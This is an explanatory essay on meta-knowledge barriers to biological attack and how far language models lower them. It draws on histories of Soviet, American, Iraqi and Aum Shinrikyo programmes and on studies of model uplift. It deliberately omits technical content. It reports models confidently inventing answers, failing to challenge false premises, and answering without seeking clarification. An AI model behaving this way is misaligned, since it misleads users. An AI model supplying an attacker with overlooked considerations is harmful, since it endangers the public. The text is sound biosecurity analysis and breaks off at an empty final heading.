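# Meta-knowledge barriers to biological attack and how far AI lowers them

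## What does it mean to say the hardest part is knowing what to ask?

A person faces a meta-knowledge barrier when they could look up an answer but do not know that the question matters. The idea has become important in debates about biological weapons because much of the relevant science is public, yet deliberate biological attacks have been rare. Some analysts think not knowing what they were missing was a more common problem for would-be attackers than a lack of facts. Whether that is right depends on the history of past weapons programmes.

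Large language models ("models" for short), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and can carry out tasks, have made this idea more important. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics of AI-enabled biological risk argued a chatbot could not give bad actors anything they could not already get from a search engine. That argument works if the hard part was getting the answer. If the hard part was knowing what to ask, the two may differ a good deal, because a model can bring up things the user didn't ask about, while a search engine only returns results for a query.

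### Facts, skills and gaps

Suppose an accomplished home cook decides to open a restaurant. The cook can find recipes, hygiene rules, tax forms and guides to commercial leases within minutes. This is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and look up. Using it still takes some work because, as an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out, written instructions need adapting to local conditions. A recipe may need adjusting for an unfamiliar oven, for example.

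The cook also needs tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that come with practice and are hard to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three kinds in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a 2026 article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as knife work. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, such as how far to cut an order before a holiday weekend. "Communal" tacit knowledge is the coordinated expertise of a group, such as a kitchen crew that has worked together for years. People disagree about how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is in biology, and Jia and colleagues think people overrate it.

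Meta-knowledge is knowledge of what one needs to know, including which questions to ask and which gaps matter. Our cook may sign a lease without asking whether the landlord will allow an extraction duct through the roof. The answer is in the lease, and the cook would have found it that afternoon if anyone had raised the question. This suggests a rough test for telling the barriers apart. If asking the question would have been enough, the person lacked meta-knowledge. If the person would still have been stuck, they lacked facts, skill, money or something else. The test is hard to apply after the fact because almost any failure can look in hindsight like a question nobody asked.

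Integration, finally, means making the separate parts of a project work together. A restaurant can have an excellent menu and a well-equipped kitchen and still fall behind during the dinner rush because half the dishes need the same oven. Someone working only on the menu or only on the kitchen would not see this problem. Meta-knowledge gaps arise easily in integration because the important questions are about how the parts interact.

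The phrase "meta-knowledge barrier" has no settled origin, though the idea appears under several wordings. Management writers and psychologists use "metaknowledge" in a narrower sense. *Managing Overconfidence* (Russo and Schoemaker, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992) defines it as "an understanding of the limits of our knowledge", and *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) uses it for knowing how much one knows and where that knowledge stops. Both definitions concern confidence. A person could meet them by saying "there is a lot about restaurants I don't know" and still not know to ask about the duct. The wider sense, which includes knowing which gaps matter, is the relevant one for biological attack.

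Someone who has meta-knowledge could write much of it down as a checklist, so publishing a list of the questions an attacker should ask would itself lower the barrier. The discussion below therefore describes the design and results of studies but omits their technical content, and it takes its worked examples from harmless fields.

### Asking as a skill

*The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (Petrie, 1981) starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. A man has no need to inquire into what he knows, and he cannot inquire into what he doesn't know, because he does not know what he is looking for. Taken strictly, this would make learning impossible. In practice people know a little about most things, so the question is how much they need to know before they can think of useful things to ask.

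Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, tried to measure this. They had noticed that at a seminar on computer techniques meant for beginners, the beginners asked very little and more expert programmers dominated the discussion. They recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors, and gave half of them up to 50 minutes of training on a simple editor. Every student then read a manual for a different editor, a sentence or two at a time, and said aloud any questions they had. Half had an easy manual and half a hard one. The experimenter did not answer any of the questions.

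With the easy manual, the untrained students asked 20.9 questions on average and the trained students asked 6.5. With the hard manual, the untrained students asked fewer, 16.2 compared with 19.1. Miyake and Norman argue that beginners confused by expert material lack the framework they need to form questions about it. The reversal between manuals is the main result, and it is solid. But the gap on the hard manual alone is small compared with the differences between individuals, and it is statistically significant only after adjusting for how talkative each student was in an earlier task about a board game. Miyake and Norman also counted questions without grading their importance, so their experiment shows that beginners ask fewer questions about hard material, but not whether they ask the right ones.

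In *Epistemic akrasia and epistemic virtue*, the philosopher Christopher Hookway treats inquiry as an activity, like cooking or driving, that a person can carry out well or badly, and its success depends on asking the right questions. An inquiry can fail because a credulous person asks too few questions or because an overcautious person asks too many. A list of four hundred things that might go wrong with a restaurant is not much more useful than no list. Much of an experienced inquirer's skill is that unhelpful questions don't occur to them.

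Hookway adds that a belief often enters someone's reasoning only when a question brings it to mind. The cook may know from years of renting flats that landlords restrict alterations, but will not use that knowledge if the question of alterations never comes up while reading the restaurant's lease. So a person can fail even when they already know the decisive fact. Hookway argues that a rulebook cannot fully fix this, because someone has to judge when each rule applies, and applying a further rule for that would itself take judgment. People need trained intuition about which questions deserve attention. Lani Watson, another philosopher, treats good questioning as a skill that schools can and should teach, which suggests that the barrier, where it exists, need not be permanent.

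Asking questions is only one of the skills involved. De Ridder's *Online illusions of understanding* (Cardiff University, 2020) describes "meta-cognitive" tasks that steer an inquiry without supplying answers: asking good questions, choosing a strategy for answering them, judging the quality of the evidence, and deciding when to stop. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025), whose list draws on de Ridder and Hookway, splits the last task into recognising that one has answered the question at hand and judging that one has covered all or most of the relevant lines of investigation. The cook who has found out what an alcohol licence costs has done the first. The second means knowing whether licences, leases and ovens are all the cook needs to consider, which is much harder to judge.

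De Ridder worries that people hand these tasks over to the internet without noticing. Autocomplete reflects the questions other people commonly type, along with their mistaken assumptions. A search engine does little to correct a badly framed question, and its endless links give no sign of when the job is done. The cook will feel well prepared after an evening of reading, but that feeling is poor evidence of being prepared.

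Experiments on "fault trees", which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, support this. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people trees for a car that fails to start, with branches such as a weak battery or a fuel fault and a final branch for "all other problems". Some trees left out major branches, which should have led people to put more weight on "all other problems". But people were quite insensitive to the omissions, and experienced garage mechanics were as insensitive as college students. Russo and Schoemaker, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describe a later study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo removed six of twelve causes from one branch of a tree and showed the result to managers in the hospitality industry. The managers assigned very little of the missing causes' probability to "all other".

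Expertise helps somewhat. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a study of the same bias in experts and laymen, found that people who knew more about the field made smaller errors, but they too failed to allow fully for what was missing. These experiments give people a ready-made list, which may make them less alert to omissions than if they had written their own. Still, the results suggest that a plan seeming complete to its maker is weak evidence that it is complete, even when the maker knows the field.

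### Ten things to get right

A few gaps can matter a lot, even for a cook who seems well prepared. If opening the restaurant involves ten necessary considerations, and the cook notices each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of noticing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the probability for each consideration rises to 0.95, the chance of noticing all ten rises to about 60%.

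A modest improvement in all ten has multiplied the result by more than five. If a friend instead makes sure the cook remembers the extraction duct, and the other nine stay at 0.8, the chance rises only from 11% to 13%. On this model, an adviser who helps slightly with everything raises the chance much more than one who helps perfectly with one thing.

The figures depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

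| Assumption | Each noticed with probability 0.8 | Each noticed with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten considerations, one attempt | 11% | 60% |
| Twenty considerations, one attempt | 1% | 36% |
| Ten considerations, and the cook solves each noticed problem with probability 0.9 | 4% | 21% |
| Ten considerations, after two failures that each reveal one missed consideration | 68% | 99% |

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. People who have worked in restaurants tend to notice many more of the ten items than people who haven't. If half of all would-be owners notice everything and the other half notice each item with probability 0.6, the average is still 0.8, but about half of the owners notice all ten, compared with 11% in the simple calculation. The barrier is then very low for some people and nearly impassable for others, and the average doesn't show that difference.

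People can also learn from failure. A cook who misses two considerations, and finds out about each from an inspector or a lack of customers, can correct them and try again, which is why the last row of the table looks much more hopeful than the first. A project benefits less if it can't survive a failure, allows only one attempt, or fails in ways that are hard to diagnose.

Noticing a problem is not enough to solve it, since the cook may see that the kitchen needs a duct but have no money to install one. Real projects also seldom have ten strictly necessary parts, because luck, a workaround or a forgiving customer makes up for some omissions. The calculation shows how a capable person with good information can fail more often than seems reasonable, but it does not estimate how often people fail at a particular task. Nobody has measured the numbers needed to make that estimate for biology.

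### Someone else to raise the question

People cannot easily report gaps they haven't noticed. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* explains that I can sensibly claim that you don't know that you don't know something, but to claim the same about myself, I seem to need the very insight the claim says I lack. The usual remedy is another person, such as the partner, accountant or former employer who asks a restaurateur about the duct. Hookway describes the corresponding failure in joint inquiry, when one participant does not point out that nobody has asked a relevant question.

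Sandbrink (2023), a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, was early to suggest, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, that a model might take over the task of knowing what to ask. Sandbrink wrote that models, unlike search engines, can synthesise knowledge from many sources, tailor it to non-experts, and "proactively point out variables that the user did not know to inquire about". This last ability is the meta-knowledge argument. Sandbrink suggested that it gives current or future models the potential to teach better than a search engine, but left open whether the models of 2023 already did.

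We can find out by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. A model that only repeats what a search would have found provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Sandbrink called for studies that make this comparison. The uplift may be smaller than the argument implies. Clark and colleagues warn that a conversational format can mask the expertise needed to use a model well, so that its users, too, think they have learned more than they have.

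A model that raised every overlooked question would still leave the other obstacles in place. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses that access to information is typically an early stage in a longer chain, and that causing harm also requires carrying out the later, physical stages. At the time, its authors knew of no empirical study connecting the information people get from models to success in those stages.

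## Did past weapons programmes fail because they did not know what they were missing?

Much of what outsiders know about daily work in biological weapons programmes comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. She and a colleague recorded oral histories with scientists, technicians, managers and administrators who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. Her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argued that having the right information and expertise does not guarantee success, because organisation and management affect whether people can use what they know. The book that grew out of it, also called *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014), compares five programmes and counts a weapon as working only if it could cause mass casualties when delivered.

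| Programme | Length | Estimated cost | Working weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Yes |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | Yes |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years alone | No |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | No |

Even the two successful programmes, the American and the Soviet, disappointed their sponsors. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which discusses the book, Egert notes that the Americans built a complete system for research, production and testing but never a weapon that suited their armed forces. The Soviet programme spent its last two decades, and a great deal of money, on a new generation of weapons that it never completed.

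### What the veterans remembered

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the main finding of the oral histories was that expertise was the key barrier, and that expertise in civilian biology did not transfer directly to weapons work. When the Soviet authorities founded the Vector institute in the 1970s, they staffed it with leading researchers from the local university in Novosibirsk. These researchers still took about five years to learn the new work, even with experienced weapons scientists from another facility there to train them. The American programme recruited from universities such as Harvard and MIT but had no experienced weapons scientists to teach its recruits, and its veterans told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough.

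The same is true of nuclear weapons. She cites research from the 1990s, also based on interviews, which found that it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a nuclear weapons physicist.

But "expertise" covers facts, skill and meta-knowledge. If we know only that newcomers needed five years to catch up, we can't tell which of these took the time. So we can't yet conclude much about meta-knowledge from the finding that expertise was the main barrier.

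In one of the interviews, soon after the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian former weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. The scientist said it would be easy. She then asked the scientist to describe the whole process. At each stage the scientist thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain, including a range of expertise that no single person would have, and finally admitted that it was not so simple. Veterans of the American weapons programme also called it easy at first, then changed their minds as they went through the details.

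Like the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments, the veterans overlooked things despite their experience. They had the relevant knowledge, but didn't think of much of it until they were asked. A planner without their experience could go through the same stages and think of very little. But the veterans were mostly listing things that terrorists would have to acquire, and terrorists who knew they needed a team of specialists would still have to assemble one. Her request for more detail may also have signalled that the first answer was wrong. The exchange is good evidence that people underestimate the task, but it doesn't show that a better list of questions would have been enough to complete it.

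### Documents without their authors

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes how Stepnogorsk, a production facility in Soviet Kazakhstan, struggled to make a weapon designed at a Russian institute. The institute had sent extensive documentation, but production still took five years to achieve. The staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three additional years of experiments and testing, and the result differed from the original design. Staff at another Soviet facility had the documents for a different weapon but also failed to produce it without its designers on site.

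Vogel studied a former production facility in Kazakhstan for *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* and similarly found that developing a militarily useful weapon took more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

It is hard to tell from the success of the in-person visit in the Stepnogorsk case whether asking the right question would have been enough, because a visit helps with several problems. The staff may not have known what to ask. If they had, a letter could in principle have settled it, since they and the designers were on the same side. The designers may also not have known what to tell them, since, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out, people are often unaware of the habits that make their own work succeed. Or the missing skill may have been something no letter could convey.

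A physics example she gives to Hear This Idea separates them better. During the Cold War, Soviet laboratories reported measurements of sapphire quality so much higher than Western ones that Western scientists suspected the Soviets of making them up. The method involved hanging a piece of sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a scientist from there visited a British laboratory and showed the staff that the difference was the grease. The British staff had been using animal grease, while the Soviet researchers ran the thread behind an ear or under the nose to pick up oil from the skin.

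The British scientists could have learned this in one sentence if they had thought to ask about the grease, so they had a meta-knowledge gap. Even after the visitor showed them the trick, they needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the demonstration gave them a reason to keep trying by showing that the result was possible.

The timing at Stepnogorsk looks similar. If the three years of adaptation were part of the five-year delay, as seems likely, more than half of that delay came after the designers had arrived and dealt with the gaps.

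### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It had also attempted several biological attacks, which apparently harmed nobody. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties. The biological programme received little scrutiny until Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed key members, some on death row. Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of that study, has summarised its findings.

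The cult did not fail for lack of money. It owned about two dozen properties in Japan and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It also had some trained people, including a physician among its senior members and a head of the biological programme who had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks none of this training applied to the work the cult had chosen.

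The cult seems not to have known what it was missing. Bleek describes its efforts to acquire weapons as marked by short attention spans and little regard for technical difficulty. Several members travelled to an archive in Serbia to research Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. The cult kept trying to make biological weapons after repeated failures and attempted corrections, but never succeeded. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lead groups like his into a dead end. He would have had less reason to believe this if he had known which problem had defeated the programme.

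Other explanations fit the same events. Bleek thinks the case particularly shows the importance of specialised tacit knowledge. The cult was also poorly managed. Bleek attributes its struggles as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. Asahara's subordinates had reason to withhold bad news, since the cult had killed a member who tried to leave.

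Secrecy also harmed the cult's weapons programme. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. According to Egert, it also lost tacit knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

Bleek calls Aum's failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. The failure is therefore good evidence that a biological programme faces many obstacles, but we can't infer much from it about which is hardest.

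The cult's chemical weapons programme had the same leader, funds and need to hide as its biological one, yet it killed people. Bad management and secrecy therefore can't fully explain the biological failure, and working with living things seems to have required something the cult lacked. We can't tell from this partial comparison whether that was practised skill or an awareness of what to ask.

### Secrecy and integration

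Secrecy can create a meta-knowledge gap even when a programme's staff collectively have all the knowledge they need. Managers of a covert programme divide the work so that each person knows as little as possible about the rest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains on the Hear This Idea podcast that a scientist who is stuck may then not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved the problem, or even who else works on the programme. At an open research institute, the scientist could find this out by talking to colleagues.

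Secrecy also affects staffing. Iraq replaced competent scientists with people loyal to the government, and a dentist ran one of the South African facilities. Managers who lack the expertise for their jobs may tighten secrecy further to hide their failures. In the Soviet programme, where failure could lead to dismissal or arrest, staff often falsified results, as Spelling notes in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues. Falsified results hide problems from the people most likely to recognise them.

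Integration depends on somebody knowing how the parts fit together. Montgomery, another reviewer in the roundtable, points to the book's account of people who move around a weapons complex and learn who knows what. This is a form of meta-knowledge, though it is more about colleagues than science. His example of a manager who joined up separate teams is Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first nuclear weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a programme also needs someone to keep politicians informed and willing to pay, as General Leslie Groves did for the atomic bomb project. The American biological programme had no equivalent of Groves, and its projects stopped and started as support came and went.

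But bad organisation does not reliably predict failure. Hymans, a political scientist, asks in the same roundtable how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its structure was as harmful as the book argues. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists some protection from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, and credits particular facility directors and political figures who worked around the system. She also points to South Africa, where the programme was free of political and military interference and its director used that freedom to enrich himself.

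### Telling the explanations apart

Records made at the time would best show why a programme failed. If minutes showed that a team was stuck for months and then progressed quickly once somebody raised an overlooked issue, that would be evidence of a meta-knowledge barrier. If the team had identified the problem early and still needed years of practice, the barrier was skill. If another team in the programme had already solved it, the barrier was secrecy or management. Interviews decades later seldom give the order of events in that much detail.

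Some gaps were obvious without an adviser to point them out. Iraq and Libya both bought centrifuge equipment for their nuclear programmes and left it in its delivery crates because they had nobody who could use it. Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that how much a new tool helps a weapons developer depends on the developer's existing capabilities and "absorptive capacity", the ability to make use of outside help.

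Another test would be to study what people forget. Manual skills fade without practice, while a memory of what to watch out for might last longer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's informed guess is that Soviet veterans who had been away from the work for thirty years would need time to recover their tacit skills, but might still find the task easier than newcomers would. If so, part of their advantage would come from something that lasts longer than manual skill, plausibly meta-knowledge. *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), an article about scientists from a Kazakh weapons facility, says that assessing how such knowledge erodes will require new measures.

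Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book also examines only five programmes. Egert counts eight factors in her framework, three inside a programme and five outside it. If each were a simple yes or no, there would be 2^8, or 256, possible combinations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the factors interact, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of the parts. That may well be true, but it means five cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. Only one of the five, Aum, was a terrorist group, and she says its organisation, resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are.

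A different objection is that many governments may not have tried very hard. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen state programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most had fewer than 100 staff, and only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed large-scale capabilities. Cross and Carus think states lacked interest mainly because they saw little military use for the weapons. Some programmes began because influential scientists promoted them, and officials looked for a purpose afterwards.

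If they are right, we can learn little from the small programmes about what would stop a determined effort. Hymans similarly argues that South Africa's programme did its main job, which was to supply assassination weapons, and that it counts as a failure only against a larger goal that nobody had set for it. Still, difficulty and low demand are hard to separate, because generals have less use for a weapon that is hard to get working. Cross and Carus also note that covert assassinations may have gone undetected, so the record may be missing some successes.

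The history supports treating unrecognised gaps as one of several barriers, but not as the hardest one. The best evidence is the contrast between Vector and the American programme. Vector's staff worked beside experienced people who could tell them what mattered, and they needed about five years, while the Americans needed about two decades. Guidance may have saved a great deal of time, but the two programmes differed in many other ways, and Vector's teachers taught practical skills as well as which questions to ask. Even with guidance, some of the best researchers in their field took about five years to learn the work.

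## How could a language model supply what its user did not think to ask?

A model can sometimes mention the extraction duct to a cook who didn't think to ask about it, because it produces answers differently from a search engine.

A search engine ranks the pages in its index by how well they match the words of a query. If the cook searches for "restaurant lease rent review", the results will be about rent reviews. A model composes its reply from patterns it learned in training and everything the cook has typed so far. People who write about restaurant leases often discuss ducts too, so the model may mention ducts even if the cook asked only about rent.

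The difference is smaller in practice, because a search for "checklist for opening a restaurant" will find many pages of things a beginner wouldn't think of, and the duct may well be among them. Unlike a checklist, a model can take account of the cook's building, menu and budget, and skip whatever doesn't apply. We should therefore test whether a model helps by comparing it with a good checklist, which is harder to beat than a single narrow search.

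### Five kinds of help

The cook may start with an aim too vague to look up, such as opening a small place that serves family recipes. A model can break it into premises, licences, equipment, staff and money, and ask about each. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews users in this way and turns their answers into a detailed request for a model. In a trial with four people, the system's requests contained 91% of the elements the researchers looked for, compared with 42% in requests the same people wrote alone.

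Four people are too few for those numbers to mean much. But Sankar and colleagues also explain why an interview is necessary. Software that merely rewords a request can expand or reorder what is there, but it would have to make up any constraint the user never stated, because only the user knows details such as a cook's budget.

A model can also include a consideration the user didn't ask about, such as the duct, in its answer to a question about rent. *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary clarifying question such as "How many seats?", which requests information the system has already identified as missing. The paper's system, PROPER, uses one model to list relevant considerations that the user hasn't mentioned. A second step picks a fixed number of these, avoiding overlap, and a third works them into the answer.

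Adding PROPER to a small model raised its average score on patients' medical questions from 2.19 to 3.86 out of 5. The gains were smaller on programming contest problems, which are already tightly defined. GPT-5 scored the answers with a rubric that rewarded covering the user's knowledge gaps, so it favoured a system designed to cover them. Adding only a fixed number of considerations is a sensible precaution, since a model that adds forty to every answer is giving the user a checklist again. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) also argues for restraint, because when neither the user nor the system had recognised a gap, neither has much evidence that it matters. The system should therefore offer the question as something to explore, not as firm guidance.

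Patients report getting this kind of help in real life. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 18 of 25 participants said models had helped them describe their symptoms to a doctor accurately and clearly. A model suggested that one participant take earlier test results and an allergy history to the appointment. These are the patients' own impressions, and we can't tell from them whether the doctors learned anything useful.

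If the cook has already written a plan, the model can criticise it. It might point out that loan repayments start in March but the restaurant opens in June. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, using four invented patients who each open with a vague message and reveal more later. Three of them announce an unsafe plan, such as massaging a leg that may have a blood clot. Three commercial models, given no special instructions, corrected the plan in 8 of 9 conversations. In the ninth, the patient intended "to drink and sleep", and the model's reply treated the drink as water. But these patients stated the dangerous step outright. A plan that is dangerous because of what it leaves out is probably harder to detect.

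Some problems only appear when somebody combines knowledge from separate fields. Suppose the kitchen designer recommends a larger oven, the electrician knows the building's supply can't power it, and the accountant knows there is no money for an upgrade. A model can draw on all three fields at once if the cook has told it what each specialist said.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product problems with or without AI, either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Individuals with AI matched the quality of pairs without it. Research specialists without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they had AI. This is good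 evidence that a model can partly substitute for a colleague from another field. But the participants didn't have to make the products they proposed, so the experiment tested the integration of the two fields only at the planning stage.

Finally, the cook can hand over a whole task, such as preparing an application for an alcohol licence. To finish it, the model has to deal with the form's questions about opening hours, music and neighbours, so the cook never needs to know they exist. If this works, it removes more of the meta-knowledge barrier than any advice could. But the model might wrongly assume there will be no live music and produce a complete application with that error in it.

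*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in research agents, models that plan and run their own searches and then write a long, cited report. It first examines what people leave out of their requests. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks, and in 176 cases their final request contained information missing from their first attempt. The first attempts lacked limits on scope in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

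Wen and colleagues then removed such details from standard test questions and gave three agents both versions. Removing scope or terminology usually made the reports significantly worse at meeting the original need, while removing preferences had less effect. The citations were just as accurate, so checking every source would not reveal that a report had answered the wrong question.

Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Their searches jumped between topics more and used more words that came from neither the request nor the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues think the agents were filling the gaps with expectations from their training. The most damaging omissions were of scope and terminology, which a beginner is likely to get wrong, though an agent's guess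 may be better than a beginner's.

### When the user leaves out the important fact

A model has only the information about the building that the cook gives it, unless it can find the rest itself. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of how well people and models do together, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

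Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group did about as well as these participants on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

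Correct answers were lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16 conversations. Even more correct answers were lost when participants who had seen a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than the models at picking out the good suggestions.

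Every participant had the full scenario, including the decisive facts, but many didn't know which facts to pass on. The University of Oxford lists this first among the study's explanations, and also notes that small changes in wording could produce very different answers. When two users described almost identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

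The study may understate how useful language models would be elsewhere. The models it tested date from 2024, and the illnesses were common ones that people could recognise or look up. Participants received £2.25 to act out somebody else's illness, while a cook with savings at stake would presumably try harder. Still, a model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix the problem, since the tested models could already name a relevant condition almost every time.

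Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario did not predict real people's scores. Researchers often test with simulated users because they are cheap, but the results of such tests may be too optimistic.

### Does the model ask?

A model could question its user, as a doctor questions a patient whose account is incomplete. Models can often recognise that they need more information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear questions. When asked to answer the questions, the models almost always did so directly, and even the model that sought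 clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when given relevant documents. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful, which discourages models from expressing doubt.

These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and newer ones ask more questions in some settings. In Hua and colleagues' medical conversations, 8 of 12 first replies contained at least three questions relevant to urgency. But 9 of the 12 also gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, so a patient who stopped reading early could be misled.

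A short instruction to ask questions first reduced that 9 to zero, but it was less successful at getting the models to ask the right ones. In one case, the simulated patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, but mentioned this only if the model asked or once the conversation reached a fixed point. The diabetes came up before that point in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In the case of the painful leg, a long car journey the day before came up every time, with or without the instruction.

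Experienced people still seem better than models at choosing questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), junior hospital doctors and models interviewed the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 29 correctly, 13 more than the models. The doctors asked questions that separated one possible illness from another, while the models tended to ask generic screening questions.

Asking more questions does not always help, either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to seek clarification either did so for every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *LHAW* (2026) found that on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

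Developers can train this skill to some extent. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask software users questions that were relevant and that they could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions rather than 5.1. For the cook, "What extraction rate does the kitchen need?" may be a relevant question, but it won't help if the cook has no idea how to find out.

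### Mistaken premises and confident answers

The cook may ask how soon the restaurant can start serving wine under its food licence. If a food licence doesn't cover wine, a model that replies with a date has missed the important point. Pointing this out means contradicting the user, which models don't do very reliably.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries. Each claim appeared in five forms, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the query took the most insistent form. Turning on reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage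 points. The tests used models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may do better.

A user who is confidently wrong is thus less likely to be corrected than one who asks neutrally. This weakens the case that models fill in meta-knowledge, because people with a serious gap often feel no doubt. Making a model challenge everything wouldn't solve this, because weak checking of premises "degrades general QA performance" (makes answers to ordinary questions worse), according to the subtitle of *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

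The cook may not be able to judge advice by how sure the model sounds. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning models took a neutral position less often and sounded more persuasive, both when they were right and when they were wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines an extreme case, a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model's confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, and it invented answers to 69% of 110 questions built on a false premise. Comparable small models did far better on those questions, so this is a fault of particular models and developers can reduce it, but users may not know whether their model has it.

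### Who benefits

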